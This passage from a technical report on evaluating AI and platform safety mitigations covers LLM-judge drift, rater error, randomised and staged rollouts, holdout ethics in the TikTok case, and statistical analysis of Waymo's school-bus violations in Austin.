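1. Keep every answer together with its prompt and any earlier conversation, so that a judge can score it again later.
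2. Choose one judge and one set of instructions, and apply them to stored answers from both periods.
3. Remove version names and dates, and mix the two periods in random order.
4. Draw a random sample from each period for human labelling, including answers that the judge passed, because missed failures can only be among those.
5. Use these labels to correct the change.

If the policy changed, the developer should ideally score both sets of answers under the old policy and again under the new one. A conversation that was acceptable under the old policy may count as a failure under the new one, so the two policies define different quantities to estimate.

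Blinding keeps the judge from favouring the version it expects to be better. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) did not tell the judge which model was expected to show a behaviour, and randomised the order of the two answers. Blinding cannot hide writing style, so a judge may still react differently to the two versions.

A company that buys access to its judge may not know when the judge changes. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) proposes regularly rescoring a fixed set of human-labelled answers. Changes in the product cannot affect these stored answers, so a lasting shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. In simulated monitoring, the method detected an unannounced switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge in all 60 runs. When the judge received stricter instructions, the method correctly identified it as the source of the shift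 in 110 of 120 runs.

The test for such a shift has to allow for repeated checking. An ordinary significance test, repeated whenever a new score arrived, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Yitao Li uses a sequential test that limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

Scoring a fixed set of old answers again tests only whether the judge still treats them the same way. The judge could still misread the new version's style, so this check does not replace human labels on new answers.

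### Mistakes by human raters

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct, but experts often disagree, as the clinicians in OpenAI's mental-health study did. On AgentRewardBench, pairs of experts agreed on 89% of the tasks they both labelled.

Human false alarms also matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate falls from 3.9% to 1.3%, and human raters have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. They would label 4.7% of the old answers and 2.2% of the new ones as unsafe, so the failure rate would appear to fall by 52% instead of 67%. PPI would give the same 52%, because it corrects the judge towards the human labels.

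Raters should not know which version wrote an answer, and at least two should label each answer independently. A third, more experienced rater can settle disagreements. The same raters should label answers from both periods during the same weeks, since a change in staff or training could look like an effect of the mitigation.

When several raters label each answer, a statistical model can estimate how reliable each rater is. *BayesJudge* (2026) gives every human rater a separate table of error probabilities and estimates these together with the biases of the language-model judges. Such models cannot detect a mistake that all the raters share, like misreading a policy in the same way. Including a few answers whose correct labels are already known can reveal this kind of error.

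## Randomised rollouts to users and regions

In live use, each user writes different prompts and the mix changes every week, so a developer can't compare two versions on the same prompts as in a test. The developer can still make a fair comparison by choosing at random which users or regions receive the mitigation first.

Suppose 1.0% of conversations contained a failure in the week before a release. A new jailbreak spread the following week, and the failure rate rose to 1.2% among users still on the old version but was 0.9% among treated users. The mitigation therefore cut the rate by 25%, whereas a before-and-after comparison would show a reduction of only 10%. Growth, news and seasons affect both groups alike, so they don't bias the comparison between them. The groups can still differ by chance, but the standard error accounts for that.

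Many developers already release changes in stages to catch faults early. A staged release becomes a randomised test only if the developer chooses the order at random. If employees, volunteers or low-risk countries go first, the early and late groups differ from the start.

### The unit of assignment

A rollout can randomise messages, conversations, users, organisations or regions. The choice of unit matters because the mitigation can also affect people or messages in the control group, which is called *spillover*.

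| Unit | How the mitigation spills over |
|---|---|
| Message | A user rewords a refused request and the old version answers it; earlier answers stay in the conversation |
| Conversation | A refused user opens a new chat |
| User | People use a second account or an unprotected product, or share jailbreaks and harmful answers with others |
| Organisation | Staff use personal accounts, and contractors work for several organisations |
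| Region | People travel, disguise their location or read content from elsewhere |

Larger units of assignment contain more of the spillover, but there are fewer of them. Assigning by user is a reasonable default for a chatbot, because most of the reaction to a refusal comes from the person refused. Assigning by region makes more sense for a social network, where one person's post reaches many others.

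Spillover can bias the result in either direction. Suppose two equal groups would each have 100 failures a week without a safeguard. The safeguard stops 50 in the treated group, but users get 20 of those requests through on second accounts in the control group. The treated group then has 50 failures and the control group 120, which looks like a 58% reduction, but total failures fell only from 200 to 170, or 15%. If treated users instead stop passing jailbreaks to friends in the control group, failures fall in both groups and the comparison understates the benefit.

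A trial can measure spillover if it varies how many of a person's contacts receive the mitigation. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, did this on X in Nigeria. They divided 73,136 users who had engaged with ethnic hate speech into 4,253 clusters of accounts that often mentioned one another. They assigned each cluster by coin flip to receive either video messages against hate or nothing, then switched each user's own assignment with probability 0.18. About 82% of users in a treated cluster were eligible for the videos, compared with 18% in a control cluster.

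Over 20 weeks, hate posts fell by 2.5% in the treated group (p = 0.032). Only 45.8% of that group received a video, but Jahani and colleagues rightly kept everyone in their assigned group for the comparison. People who log in often are more likely to see an advertisement, so recipients alone would not have been comparable with the control group. If the assignment had no effect on people who saw no video, the effect on recipients was a reduction of 2.5/0.458, or about 5.5%.

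Control users with many treated contacts posted about as much hate as those with few (p = 0.77). This is weak evidence against spillover in general, because only 3.4% of the accounts that participants reposted were in the trial. There was some evidence that the treatment affected people outside the trial. Among 400 accounts whose posts participants had often shared, each extra percentage point of the audience that was treated reduced hateful reposts by non-participants by 2.1% (p = 0.075).

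### Failure rates when some users talk more than others

When the lottery assigns users but the metric counts conversations, the failure rate is a ratio of two user totals. If user i has Nᵢ conversations, of which Sᵢ contain a failure, the rate is

R = ΣSᵢ / ΣNᵢ

The design effect described earlier allows for the correlation between one user's conversations, but it assumes that everyone has the same number of them. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, recommend the *delta method*, which approximates a ratio by a straight line near its true value. For a large number of users, it gives

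SE(R) = √( Σ(Sᵢ − R × Nᵢ)² ) / ΣNᵢ

The term in brackets is the user's number of failures minus the number expected at the average rate. A regression of failures on group, with errors clustered by user, gives practically the same standard error.

Suppose each group has 1,000 users and 10,000 conversations:

| Conversations per user | Failures per user | Users with old version | Users with new version |
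|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 800 | 850 |
| 5 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 55 | 0 | 80 | 90 |
| 55 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The old version fails in 300 of 10,000 conversations (3.0%) and the new one in 150 of 10,000 (1.5%). For the old version, the four kinds of user have deviations of −0.15, 0.85, −1.65 and 8.35. Squaring each deviation, multiplying it by the number of users of that kind and adding the results gives 1,702.5, so the standard error is √1,702.5 / 10,000, or 0.41 percentage points. The same calculation gives 0.31 points for the new version.

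The standard error of the difference is √(0.41² + 0.31²), or 0.52 points, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 0.5 to 2.5 points. Treating conversations as independent would give an interval of 1.1 to 1.9 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 heavy users with ten failures each, who account for 82% of the old version's variance.

Deng and colleagues found a similar error in simulations with 1,000 users of very unequal activity. The estimate's true standard error was 0.90 percentage points, while the naive formula gave 0.52 on average and the delta method gave 0.91. A mixed-effects model, which gives each user a separate rate, put the average at 54.7% instead of 66.7% because it weights light and heavy users almost equally. Its estimate is therefore reasonable for the average user but wrong for the average conversation.

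### Safeguards that change how much people post

A mitigation can also change the denominator of a safety metric. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) tested a Reddit tool that checks a draft against a community's rules and warns the writer or blocks the post. They randomly assigned 97,616 users in 33 communities and followed each for 28 days.

| | Control | Post Guidance |
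|---|---|---|
| Users | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts later removed | 30,232 | 21,995 |
| Removed, per submitted post | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| Removed, per user | 0.62 | 0.45 |

Removals fell by 16% per post but by 27% per assigned user, because the tool also discouraged people from posting. A report should give both figures. The count per assigned user has a fixed denominator and captures the whole effect, while the rate per post describes only the posts people still made.

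Restricting the analysis to people who posted is riskier. Among all assigned users, removals by human moderators barely changed (+2.7%, 95% interval −1.7% to +7.2%), but among users who submitted at least one post, they rose by 17.7%. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think this rise suggests that some people reworded posts to avoid the automatic rules. That may be true, but the tool had also changed who posted, so the two groups of posters were no longer comparable. The same restriction changed the estimated effect on days active from a 1.4% fall to a 14% rise.

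The trial also shows spillover between users. Posts written with the tool received 28.6% more comments, but they competed with control users' posts for attention. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the gain could shrink once everyone has the tool.

In the Nigerian trial, total posting fell by 4.6%. Hate posts fell by a smaller percentage, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The trial therefore gives no clear evidence that a smaller share of the remaining posts was hateful.

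*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the second, Nextdoor scored posts and comments as people created them and filtered offensive ones from the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but users in both trials showed no significant change in visits, reading or posting, including the posting of offensive content.

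Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Their browser extension hid toxic content from randomly chosen users for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the sites, and their own posts were less toxic. The platforms and filters differ, so one result does not refute the other. A developer should measure exposure and behaviour separately.

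### Adjusting for earlier behaviour

Some users had more failures than others before the trial, and by chance one group may contain more of them. A developer can reduce this noise by subtracting the part of each user's result that earlier behaviour predicts:

adjusted Yᵢ = Yᵢ − θ(Xᵢ − X̄), with θ = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X)

Y is a user's number of failures during the trial, and X is the number in an equally long period before it. Assignment cannot have affected X, so adjusting for X introduces no bias in a large trial. The adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and Y.

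The gain is small when failures are rare. Suppose each user has a stable expected number of failures per period, with mean m and variance v across users, and the actual counts vary randomly around it (a Poisson distribution). The correlation between periods is then

ρ = v / (v + m)

If users average one failure per period and their expected counts have a standard deviation of 2, ρ is 4/5 and the adjustment removes 64% of the variance. If they average 0.01 failures and their expected counts have a standard deviation of 0.02, ρ is 0.0004/0.0104, or 0.04, and the adjustment removes about 0.1%. When failures are this rare, most users who have one during the trial had none before it, so the earlier count is a poor predictor. A more common warning sign, such as the number of risky requests before the trial, may predict failures better.

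The same adjustment works for ratio metrics if the developer replaces Y with the deviations Sᵢ − R × Nᵢ. Everything used for adjustment must date from before the assignment.

### Assigning whole regions

With few regions, a formula that assumes large samples is unsafe. A *randomisation test* uses the lottery itself to calculate the p-value:

1. Calculate the average change in the failure rate in treated regions minus that in untreated ones.
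2. List every assignment the lottery could have produced, and recalculate the difference under each, leaving the data unchanged.
3. Find the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large in either direction.

Suppose a developer treats three of six regions. Failure rates change by −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4 points in the treated regions and by −0.1, 0 and +0.1 in the others. The two groups are completely separated, but there are only 20 ways to choose three regions from six, and the mirror-image assignment is equally extreme, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. As with prompts from too few sources, more data from the same regions could not lower it.

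*Matched pairs* make the comparison more precise. The developer pairs regions with similar earlier failure rates, languages and traffic, then flips a coin to decide which region in each pair receives the mitigation. If results vary between 12 regions with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the difference is 0.58 points without pairing. With a correlation of 0.8 within pairs, it falls to 0.26 points. However, pairing reduces the number of possible assignments, and the test must count only those the coin flips could have produced.

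| Design | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 regions | 20 | 0.10 |
| 3 matched pairs | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 8 regions | 70 | 0.029 |
| 6 of 12 regions | 924 | 0.002 |
| 6 matched pairs | 64 | 0.031 |

Pairing is therefore a poor choice with six regions and often a good one with 12 or more.

### Giving every region the mitigation in random order

In a *stepped-wedge* trial, every region starts without the mitigation and switches to it at a randomly chosen date. According to *The batched stepped wedge design*, such trials suit changes that are hard to remove and policies that will reach everyone anyway.

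| Region | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | New | New | New |
| B | Old | Old | New | New |
| C | Old | Old | Old | New |

Each region acts as its own control, but the new version's data come from later months on average. Suppose the mitigation does nothing and failures fall by 0.2 points a month everywhere for unrelated reasons. In the table, the average month is 1.67 for the "old" cells and 3.33 for the "new" cells, so a simple comparison would show a false improvement of 0.33 points.

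The standard model removes this trend:

y(r, t) = μ + a(r) + b(t) + θ × x(r, t) + error

Here y is the failure rate in region r and month t, a(r) is the region's usual deviation from the average μ, and b(t) is the deviation in month t that all regions share. The indicator x is 1 when the region has the mitigation and 0 otherwise, and θ is the mitigation's effect. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, observe that many published medical trials have serious flaws, including failure to adjust for time.

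The model assumes that b(t) is the same in every region and that the mitigation takes full effect immediately and stays equally effective. Both assumptions can fail for AI safeguards. A jailbreak may spread in only one language, and attackers may take weeks to find a way round a filter. *Mixed effects approach to the analysis of the stepped wedge* (Nickless, Voysey and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes calendar time from the time since a site received the intervention. A developer can replace θ with a separate effect for each month since the switch, but this widens the intervals. After the last region switches, no untreated region remains, so estimates of later effects depend entirely on the model.

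If six regions switch one at a time, there are 720 possible orders, which allows much smaller p-values than the 20 assignments above. With only six regions, however, a disturbance in one can still noticeably move the estimate.

### Switching one region on and off

A developer with a single region can run a *switchback* experiment, which alternates between versions, for example by flipping a coin each day to choose the version. Everyone in the region has the same version at any moment, so users cannot avoid the mitigation by switching to an unprotected account there.

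When a mitigation is randomly switched on or off each day, precision depends on the number of days assigned. A 20-day experiment has only 20 assignments, even if it covers millions of messages. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) accounts for this by reassigning whole blocks of time.

The main threat is *carry-over*, when one day's version affects the next day's failures. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) analyses systems in which this influence fades at a steady rate. With a standard design, the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3) instead of the usual T^(−1/2), where T is the length of the experiment. Halving the error then requires an experiment eight times as long, instead of four times. Discarding data from the first part of each block, the *burn-in period*, almost restores the usual rate.

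Burn-in works only if the influence fades quickly. In an eight-week experiment with daily blocks, discarding two hours a day leaves 56 usable blocks. If the influence lasts a week, blocks must last about two weeks, with the first week of each discarded. That leaves four blocks. If two of them run the new version, the smallest possible p-value is 2/6, or 0.33.

Switchbacks are unsuitable for account bans, for chatbots that remember earlier conversations, and for safeguards where people learn which requests will fail. They also fail when attackers notice the pattern and wait for the old version. They suit filters that act on single messages and have little lasting effect, such as spam filters.

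### Withholding a safeguard

Every design so far leaves some people without a protection that the developer could have given them. For example, in 2021 TikTok changed its recommendation system to break up streams of potentially harmful videos, but it kept the old version for 10% of US users, about 15 million people, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*. The test ran for up to a year. A 16-year-old in that group died by suicide within a month of being assigned to it. A single case cannot establish whether the safeguard would have prevented the death.

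Carville (2026) reports in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* that the internal TikTok document behind these reports describes the number of users affected as a balance between safety and the ability to measure daily use. In a letter published by the US Senate (2026), Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal accept that testing for effectiveness is common practice, but object to testing whether safety reduced engagement and to including minors. Carville and Mekelburg (2026) report in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* that TikTok denies such tests make the platform less safe for the users in them.

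The best defence of randomisation is that nobody yet knows whether the safeguard works, or whether it does damage of its own. It is weaker once good evidence exists, and it doesn't justify a group larger than the safety question requires. If nearly everyone else has the safeguard, the size of the *holdout*, the group kept without it, determines the precision. For 80% power it needs about

n = 7.84 / (r² × p)

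users, where p is the share harmed without the safeguard and r is the relative reduction to detect. If 1% of users are harmed, about 3,100 people are enough to detect a halving and 78,000 to detect a 10% reduction. Engagement needs far larger groups. If half of 150 million users are active on a given day, detecting a 0.1% relative fall in that number from one day's data takes a holdout of about 8 million.

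The formula also implies that the holdout will contain about 7.84/r² harmed people, and that the safeguard would have spared about 7.84/r of them. In a trial sized to detect a halving, that means about 16 people harmed who would have been spared, whether the harm is common or rare, because a rarer harm needs a proportionally larger holdout. This may be acceptable when the harm is a rude answer, but not when it is death. For the gravest harms, a developer should rely on tests before release or on earlier and milder outcomes, such as exposure to dangerous content.

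Several designs reduce the cost further:

- *Random order of rollout.* If a safeguard cannot reach everyone at once, somebody has to wait, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who. Nickless, Voysey and Yu (2015), in *Mixed effects approach to the analysis of the stepped wedge*, say the stepped wedge can be the more ethical choice when people expect an intervention to do more good than harm. This does not excuse slowing down a release just to collect data.
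- *Small, short holdouts without vulnerable users.* TikTok's own review recommended less than 1% of users for seven days. A former safety manager told Bloomberg that the test should have excluded minors and suicide-related content. The results would then not cover minors, but that is a smaller loss.
- *Existing protection for the control group.* *MatchLM2Lite* (2026) describes a two-week trial of a new AI model for detecting copied videos, on 10% of a video platform's traffic. Control users kept the older detector. Views of copied videos fell by 2.5%, with no significant change in time spent, and the platform then gave everyone the new model.
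- *Stopping rules.* Before the trial, the developer fixes how much harm in the holdout, or how clear a benefit, will end it, and gives someone outside the product team the power to do so. Repeated checks require adjusted significance thresholds.

None of these would justify deceiving people who had asked for protection. New York alleges in a lawsuit that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, non-working versions of safety tools they had tried to turn on (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). In a drug trial, a placebo helps separate the treatment's effect from patients' expectations, but the patients have agreed that they might receive one.

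## Comparing periods without randomisation

When a mitigation reaches everyone at once, there is no randomised control group, so the developer has to infer what would have happened without it from earlier data, from places the mitigation did not reach, or from both. Comparing only the failure rates before and after the mitigation is the weakest design, because it cannot separate the mitigation's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in between.

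### Waymo's school-bus violations in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past stopped buses of the Austin Independent School District. Waymo updated the cars' software that November, but more violations followed.

News reports date the fix to November 5, November 17 or December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator, Waymo installed the update in stages from November 5 to November 17. The recall it filed on December 10 was a legal step covering the same update, which all 3,067 affected cars already had. Violations after the recall therefore happened under the November update rather than a second fix, although a statement from the district in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles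 Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* lists the update and the recall separately.

The violations have to be pieced together from several sources. Austin ISD's letter of November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reports 19 since school began on August 19. Five of them happened after Waymo wrote on November 5 that it had updated its software. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the latest was on November 14, so all 19 happened before the rollout was complete.

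Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports another violation on December 1. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* adds December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, for a total of 24. (December 13 was a Saturday, and Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* gives December 12 instead.) The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) lists one more on January 14, which brings the total to 25 and matches the number of tickets The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports the last known violation, on March 25.

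| Period | School days | Known violations | Per 10 school days |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 4, before the update | 49 | 14 | 2.9 |
| November 5 to 17, during the rollout | 9 | 5 | 5.6 |
| November 18 to January 14 | 26 | 6 | 2.3 |
| January 15 to May 28 | 85 | 1 | 0.1 |

The school-day counts come from Austin ISD's holidays as listed by TSBVI, a Texas state school, and total 169, the number the district announced. The low count in the last row depends partly on Waymo's statement in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny quotes this statement in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) but could not check it.

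### An exact comparison of two event rates

The usual model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution, whose mean is the event rate multiplied by the *exposure*, the amount of opportunity for the event to happen. Suppose y₁ events occur in the earlier period with exposure E₁, and y₂ in the later period with exposure E₂. If the rate has not changed, each of the y₁ + y₂ events had the same chance of falling in the later period:

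π = E₂ / (E₁ + E₂)

The later count then follows a binomial distribution with y₁ + y₂ trials and probability π, which gives an exact p-value even when the counts are small.

By mid-January, Austin had 19 violations in the 58 school days up to November 17 and 6 in the 26 school days after it. If the rate had not changed, about 7.7 of the 25 violations (26/84 = 31%) would be expected in the later period. The probability of six or fewer is 0.30, and doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.61.

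The estimated rate ratio is (6/26) / (19/58) = 0.70, a fall of 30%. For an interval, the analyst takes the Clopper-Pearson limits for 6 out of 25, which are 9.4% and 45.1%, and converts each limit L with

rate ratio = [L / (1 − L)] × (E₁ / E₂)

The result is 0.23 to 1.83. The data were compatible with anything from a 77% fall to an 83% rise, so they could not show whether the fix had worked.

The choice of dates matters as much as the choice of test. If the fix is dated to November 5, there were 14 violations in the 49 school days before it and 11 in the 35 after it, a 10% rise in the daily rate. If the later period runs from after November 17 to the end of the school year, it has 7 violations in 111 days, and the daily rate falls by 81% (interval 52% to 93%, p-value about 0.0001).

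Violations became rarer, but mostly after mid-January, which makes it hard to credit the November update. Waymo had tested its cars with seven of the district's buses in early December, according to School Transportation News, and it may have made further changes based on those tests. A p-value for a drop "after January 14" would be misleading, because that boundary comes from looking at the data. Ending a period on the day of a violation also biases the comparison, though less, because it slightly inflates that period's rate.

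The Poisson model also assumes that violations occur independently. All Waymo's cars run the same software, so a single fault can cause several violations, and intervals that accounted for this would probably be wider than these.

### How exposure changes the answer

School days are a rough measure of exposure, but a better one than calendar days. Using calendar days, 91 up to November 17 and 58 after it, would give a fall of 50% instead of 30%, because the later period includes Thanksgiving and the winter break, when buses were not running.

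A Waymo can only pass a stopped bus if it encounters one, so the right exposure is the number of encounters with stopped buses. That number depends on how many cars Waymo had in Austin and on where and when they drove. No public source gives the Austin fleet size for both periods. The closest is Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026), which reports 577 Waymo vehicles registered in all of Texas in May 2026, after the company had expanded to Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. The table shows how the mid-January comparison would change if encounters per school day had grown.

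| Encounters per school day after the fix, relative to before | Rate ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.70 | 0.23 to 1.83 | 0.61 |
| 50% more | 0.47 | 0.15 to 1.22 | 0.14 |
| Twice as many | 0.35 | 0.12 to 0.92 | 0.03 |

The same 25 violations are therefore either no evidence of an improvement or fairly good evidence of one, depending on a number the public does not have. Waymo may well have that number, since its safety chief said in January that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week nationally (Education Week, 2026), and NHTSA asked in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

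Exposure also complicates comparisons with human drivers, because Waymo's tickets are counted across a whole fleet. Austin ISD's police told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of people who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo received 24 tickets. Even if each car were as careful as an average driver, a company with hundreds of cars would receive repeat tickets.

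In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it knew of happened after November 17, 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That is worrying, but it does not show that the rate stayed the same. In Austin, 111 of the year's 169 school days came after that date, so most violations would have come after it even if the fix had cut the rate by 45%. NHTSA's count also covers other cities, and Bot Mutiny notes that the agency keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

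The developer must also decide which violations the fix should have prevented. In Waymo's case, after a car stopped for a bus, the software could wrongly register the car as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and traced it to a software release from August that it deployed widely in mid-September. The violation on January 12 had a different cause, at least in part. According to the NTSB, the car stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant wrongly answered no. The update could have removed the original fault completely and still left violations like this one. The difference in cause would matter to an engineer checking the update, but a parent would care about the total number of violations.

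### Interrupted time series

Comparing the average before a mitigation with the average after it cannot separate the mitigation's effect from a trend that was already under way. Suppose a chatbot's failure rate starts at 20 per 100,000 conversations and falls by 0.5 every week for unrelated reasons. A mitigation that has no effect launches after week 12. The average rate is 17.25 in the first 12 weeks and 11.25 in the next 12, so the mitigation appears to have reduced failures by 35%.

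An *interrupted time series* uses the trend before the launch to predict what would have followed without it. The usual model is a *segmented regression*, which fits one straight line before the launch and another after it:

y(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D(t) + β₃(t − T)D(t) + error

Here y(t) is the failure rate in week t, T is the first week after the launch, and D(t) is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. β₁ is the weekly trend before the launch, β₂ is the change in level at the launch, and β₃ is the change in the weekly trend. The estimated effect k weeks after T is β₂ + β₃k. In the example, β₁ is −0.5 and both β₂ and β₃ are zero, so the estimated effect is correctly zero.

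A filter that blocks a known attack should mainly change the level. If attackers gradually find ways round it, β₃ will be positive and the early benefit will shrink, which β₂ alone would not show.

Estimating the trend reduces precision. With 12 independent weeks on each side, the standard error of β₂ is about twice that of the simple difference between the two averages. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued in a straight line, which becomes less plausible with each week after the launch because, for example, a falling rate cannot go below zero.

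When a mitigation is rolled out gradually, the break between the two lines has no single date. The simplest remedy is to leave the rollout weeks out of the regression. In Austin, this would exclude November 5 to 17, although the 26 violations are too few to estimate two separate trends. A mitigation can also look more effective than it is if it launches after an unusually bad period. Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing a rise in violations, so part of any later fall could be regression to the mean.

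*Seasonality* can also imitate an effect. A homework assistant will have different users in July than in May, and a mitigation launched in June may appear to cause the change. The analyst can add an indicator for each month, or a smooth annual cycle:

γ₁ sin(2πt/52) + γ₂ cos(2πt/52)

Either method needs more than a year of earlier data, preferably several years. With only six months of data, no regression can separate the effect of a mitigation introduced in June from the usual summer change.

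### How much 24 correlated weeks are worth

Ordinary regression treats each week's error as independent, although successive weeks in one region are usually correlated. A common model makes each error equal to ρ times the previous week's error plus fresh noise, so that ρ is the correlation between neighbouring weeks. The effective number of independent weeks, out of n, is then roughly

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

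With ρ = 0.5, 24 weeks are worth 24 × 0.5/1.5 = 8.

Suppose the weekly failure rate has a standard deviation of 2 per 100,000, and its mean falls by 2 per 100,000 between the 12 weeks before a launch and the 12 weeks after it. If the weeks were independent, the fall would be 2.4 standard errors from zero. If adjacent weeks are correlated with ρ = 0.5, it is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero and no longer significant at the 5% level.

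Splitting the weeks into days does not help, because neighbouring days are even more alike. The analyst can include the correlation in the regression model, or use standard errors that allow for it, such as the Newey-West formula. Both methods estimate the correlation from the data, and estimates from a short series tend to be too low. Even a corrected interval for a 24-week study is therefore likely to be somewhat too narrow.

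### Difference-in-differences

A region without the mitigation can show what the trend would have been. Suppose a developer launches a filter in one region and not in another, and measures failures per 100,000 conversations:

| Region | Before | After | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 12 | 7 | −5 | 0.58 |
| Untreated | 10 | 8 | −2 | 0.80 |

*Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change in the untreated region from the change in the treated one, which gives −5 − (−2) = −3 per 100,000. On the ratio scale, the effect is 0.583/0.80 = 0.73, a reduction of 27%.

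The method allows the two regions to have different failure rates from the start. It requires *parallel trends*, meaning that the treated region's failure rate would have changed by the same amount as the untreated region's if the developer had not launched the filter. Nobody can observe this directly, because the treated region did get the filter.

Trends that are parallel in absolute terms may not be parallel in relative terms. If both regions' failure rates would have fallen by 2 per 100,000 without the filter, the treated region would have ended at 10 per 100,000, and the filter prevented 3 failures per 100,000. If both rates would have fallen by 20%, the treated region would have ended at 9.6, and the filter prevented 2.6.

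Here the two answers are close because the regions started at similar levels. If the mitigation does nothing and failures halve anyway, from 20 to 10 in the region that received it and from 10 to 5 in the other, the ratio scale correctly shows no effect, but the absolute scale shows a false improvement of 5. The developer should choose the scale before seeing the result. Ratios are often more plausible when a shared cause, such as a change in the judge's strictness or a safer base model, changes failures by the same factor everywhere.

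Suppose each of the four rates comes from 10 million conversations, so the counts are 1,200, 700, 1,000 and 800. If the counts follow Poisson distributions, the standard error of the absolute effect is

√(1,200 + 700 + 1,000 + 800) / 10,000,000

or 0.61 per 100,000, and the 95% interval runs from −4.2 to −1.8. It looks convincing, but it covers only random variation in the counts. It leaves out the possibility that the regions would have drifted apart anyway, because of a local jailbreak, for example. If such drifts have a standard deviation of 2 per 100,000 in each region, the difference between two regions has one of 2.8, and an effect of −3 is unremarkable.

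With only one region on each side, the developer cannot estimate that variation, however many conversations there are. Past changes in the gap between the two regions help a little. If the gap regularly moved by 3 per 100,000 from one quarter to the next before the launch, the developer has no good reason to attribute another move of that size to the filter.

### When there are only a few regions

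With several regions that received the mitigation and several that did not, the analyst can measure how much the changes vary between regions, but must still allow for correlation over time. When Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan tested invented laws with a method that ignores this correlation, they found false effects for up to 45% of them.

They also found a simple remedy that works even with few regions. The analyst averages each region's data separately before and after the launch, calculates the change between the two averages, and compares the changes in treated and untreated regions. For example, suppose failures changed by −6, −5 and −1 per 100,000 in three treated regions, and by −3, −2, −2, −2 and −1 in five untreated ones. The average changes are −4 and −2, so the estimated effect is −2. An ordinary t-test on these eight changes gives an interval from −4.9 to +0.9.

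The *wild cluster bootstrap* is an alternative that keeps all the time periods:

1. Fit the regression with the mitigation's effect set to zero, and keep the residuals.
2. For each region, flip a coin to decide whether to reverse the signs of all its residuals. Add these to the fitted values to create an artificial dataset with no true effect.
3. Fit the full regression to the artificial data and calculate the effect divided by its clustered standard error.
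4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of artificial results at least as far from zero as the real one.

Reversing all of a region's residuals together preserves their correlation over time. The method usually gives more reliable p-values than clustered standard errors when there are perhaps 10 to 20 regions.

The procedure still needs several treated regions. With only six regions in total, the smallest possible p-value is normally 0.03, the same as for six matched pairs. With a single treated region, the procedure hardly ever detects a real effect, even with 50 untreated regions, because that region's large residual enters every artificial dataset. Leaving the effect in the model at step 1 causes the opposite error: the test far too often detects effects that don't exist.

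### Launches at different times

Developers often launch a mitigation in one region after another. The standard analysis is a *two-way fixed-effects regression*, which has the same region and period terms as the stepped-wedge model. It can give misleading estimates even when trends are parallel.

Suppose two regions each have 10 failures per 100,000 and would stay at 10 without a mitigation. The mitigation prevents 2 of these in its first month and 6 in its second, perhaps because the developer tunes it after launch.

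| Region | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, launch in month 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
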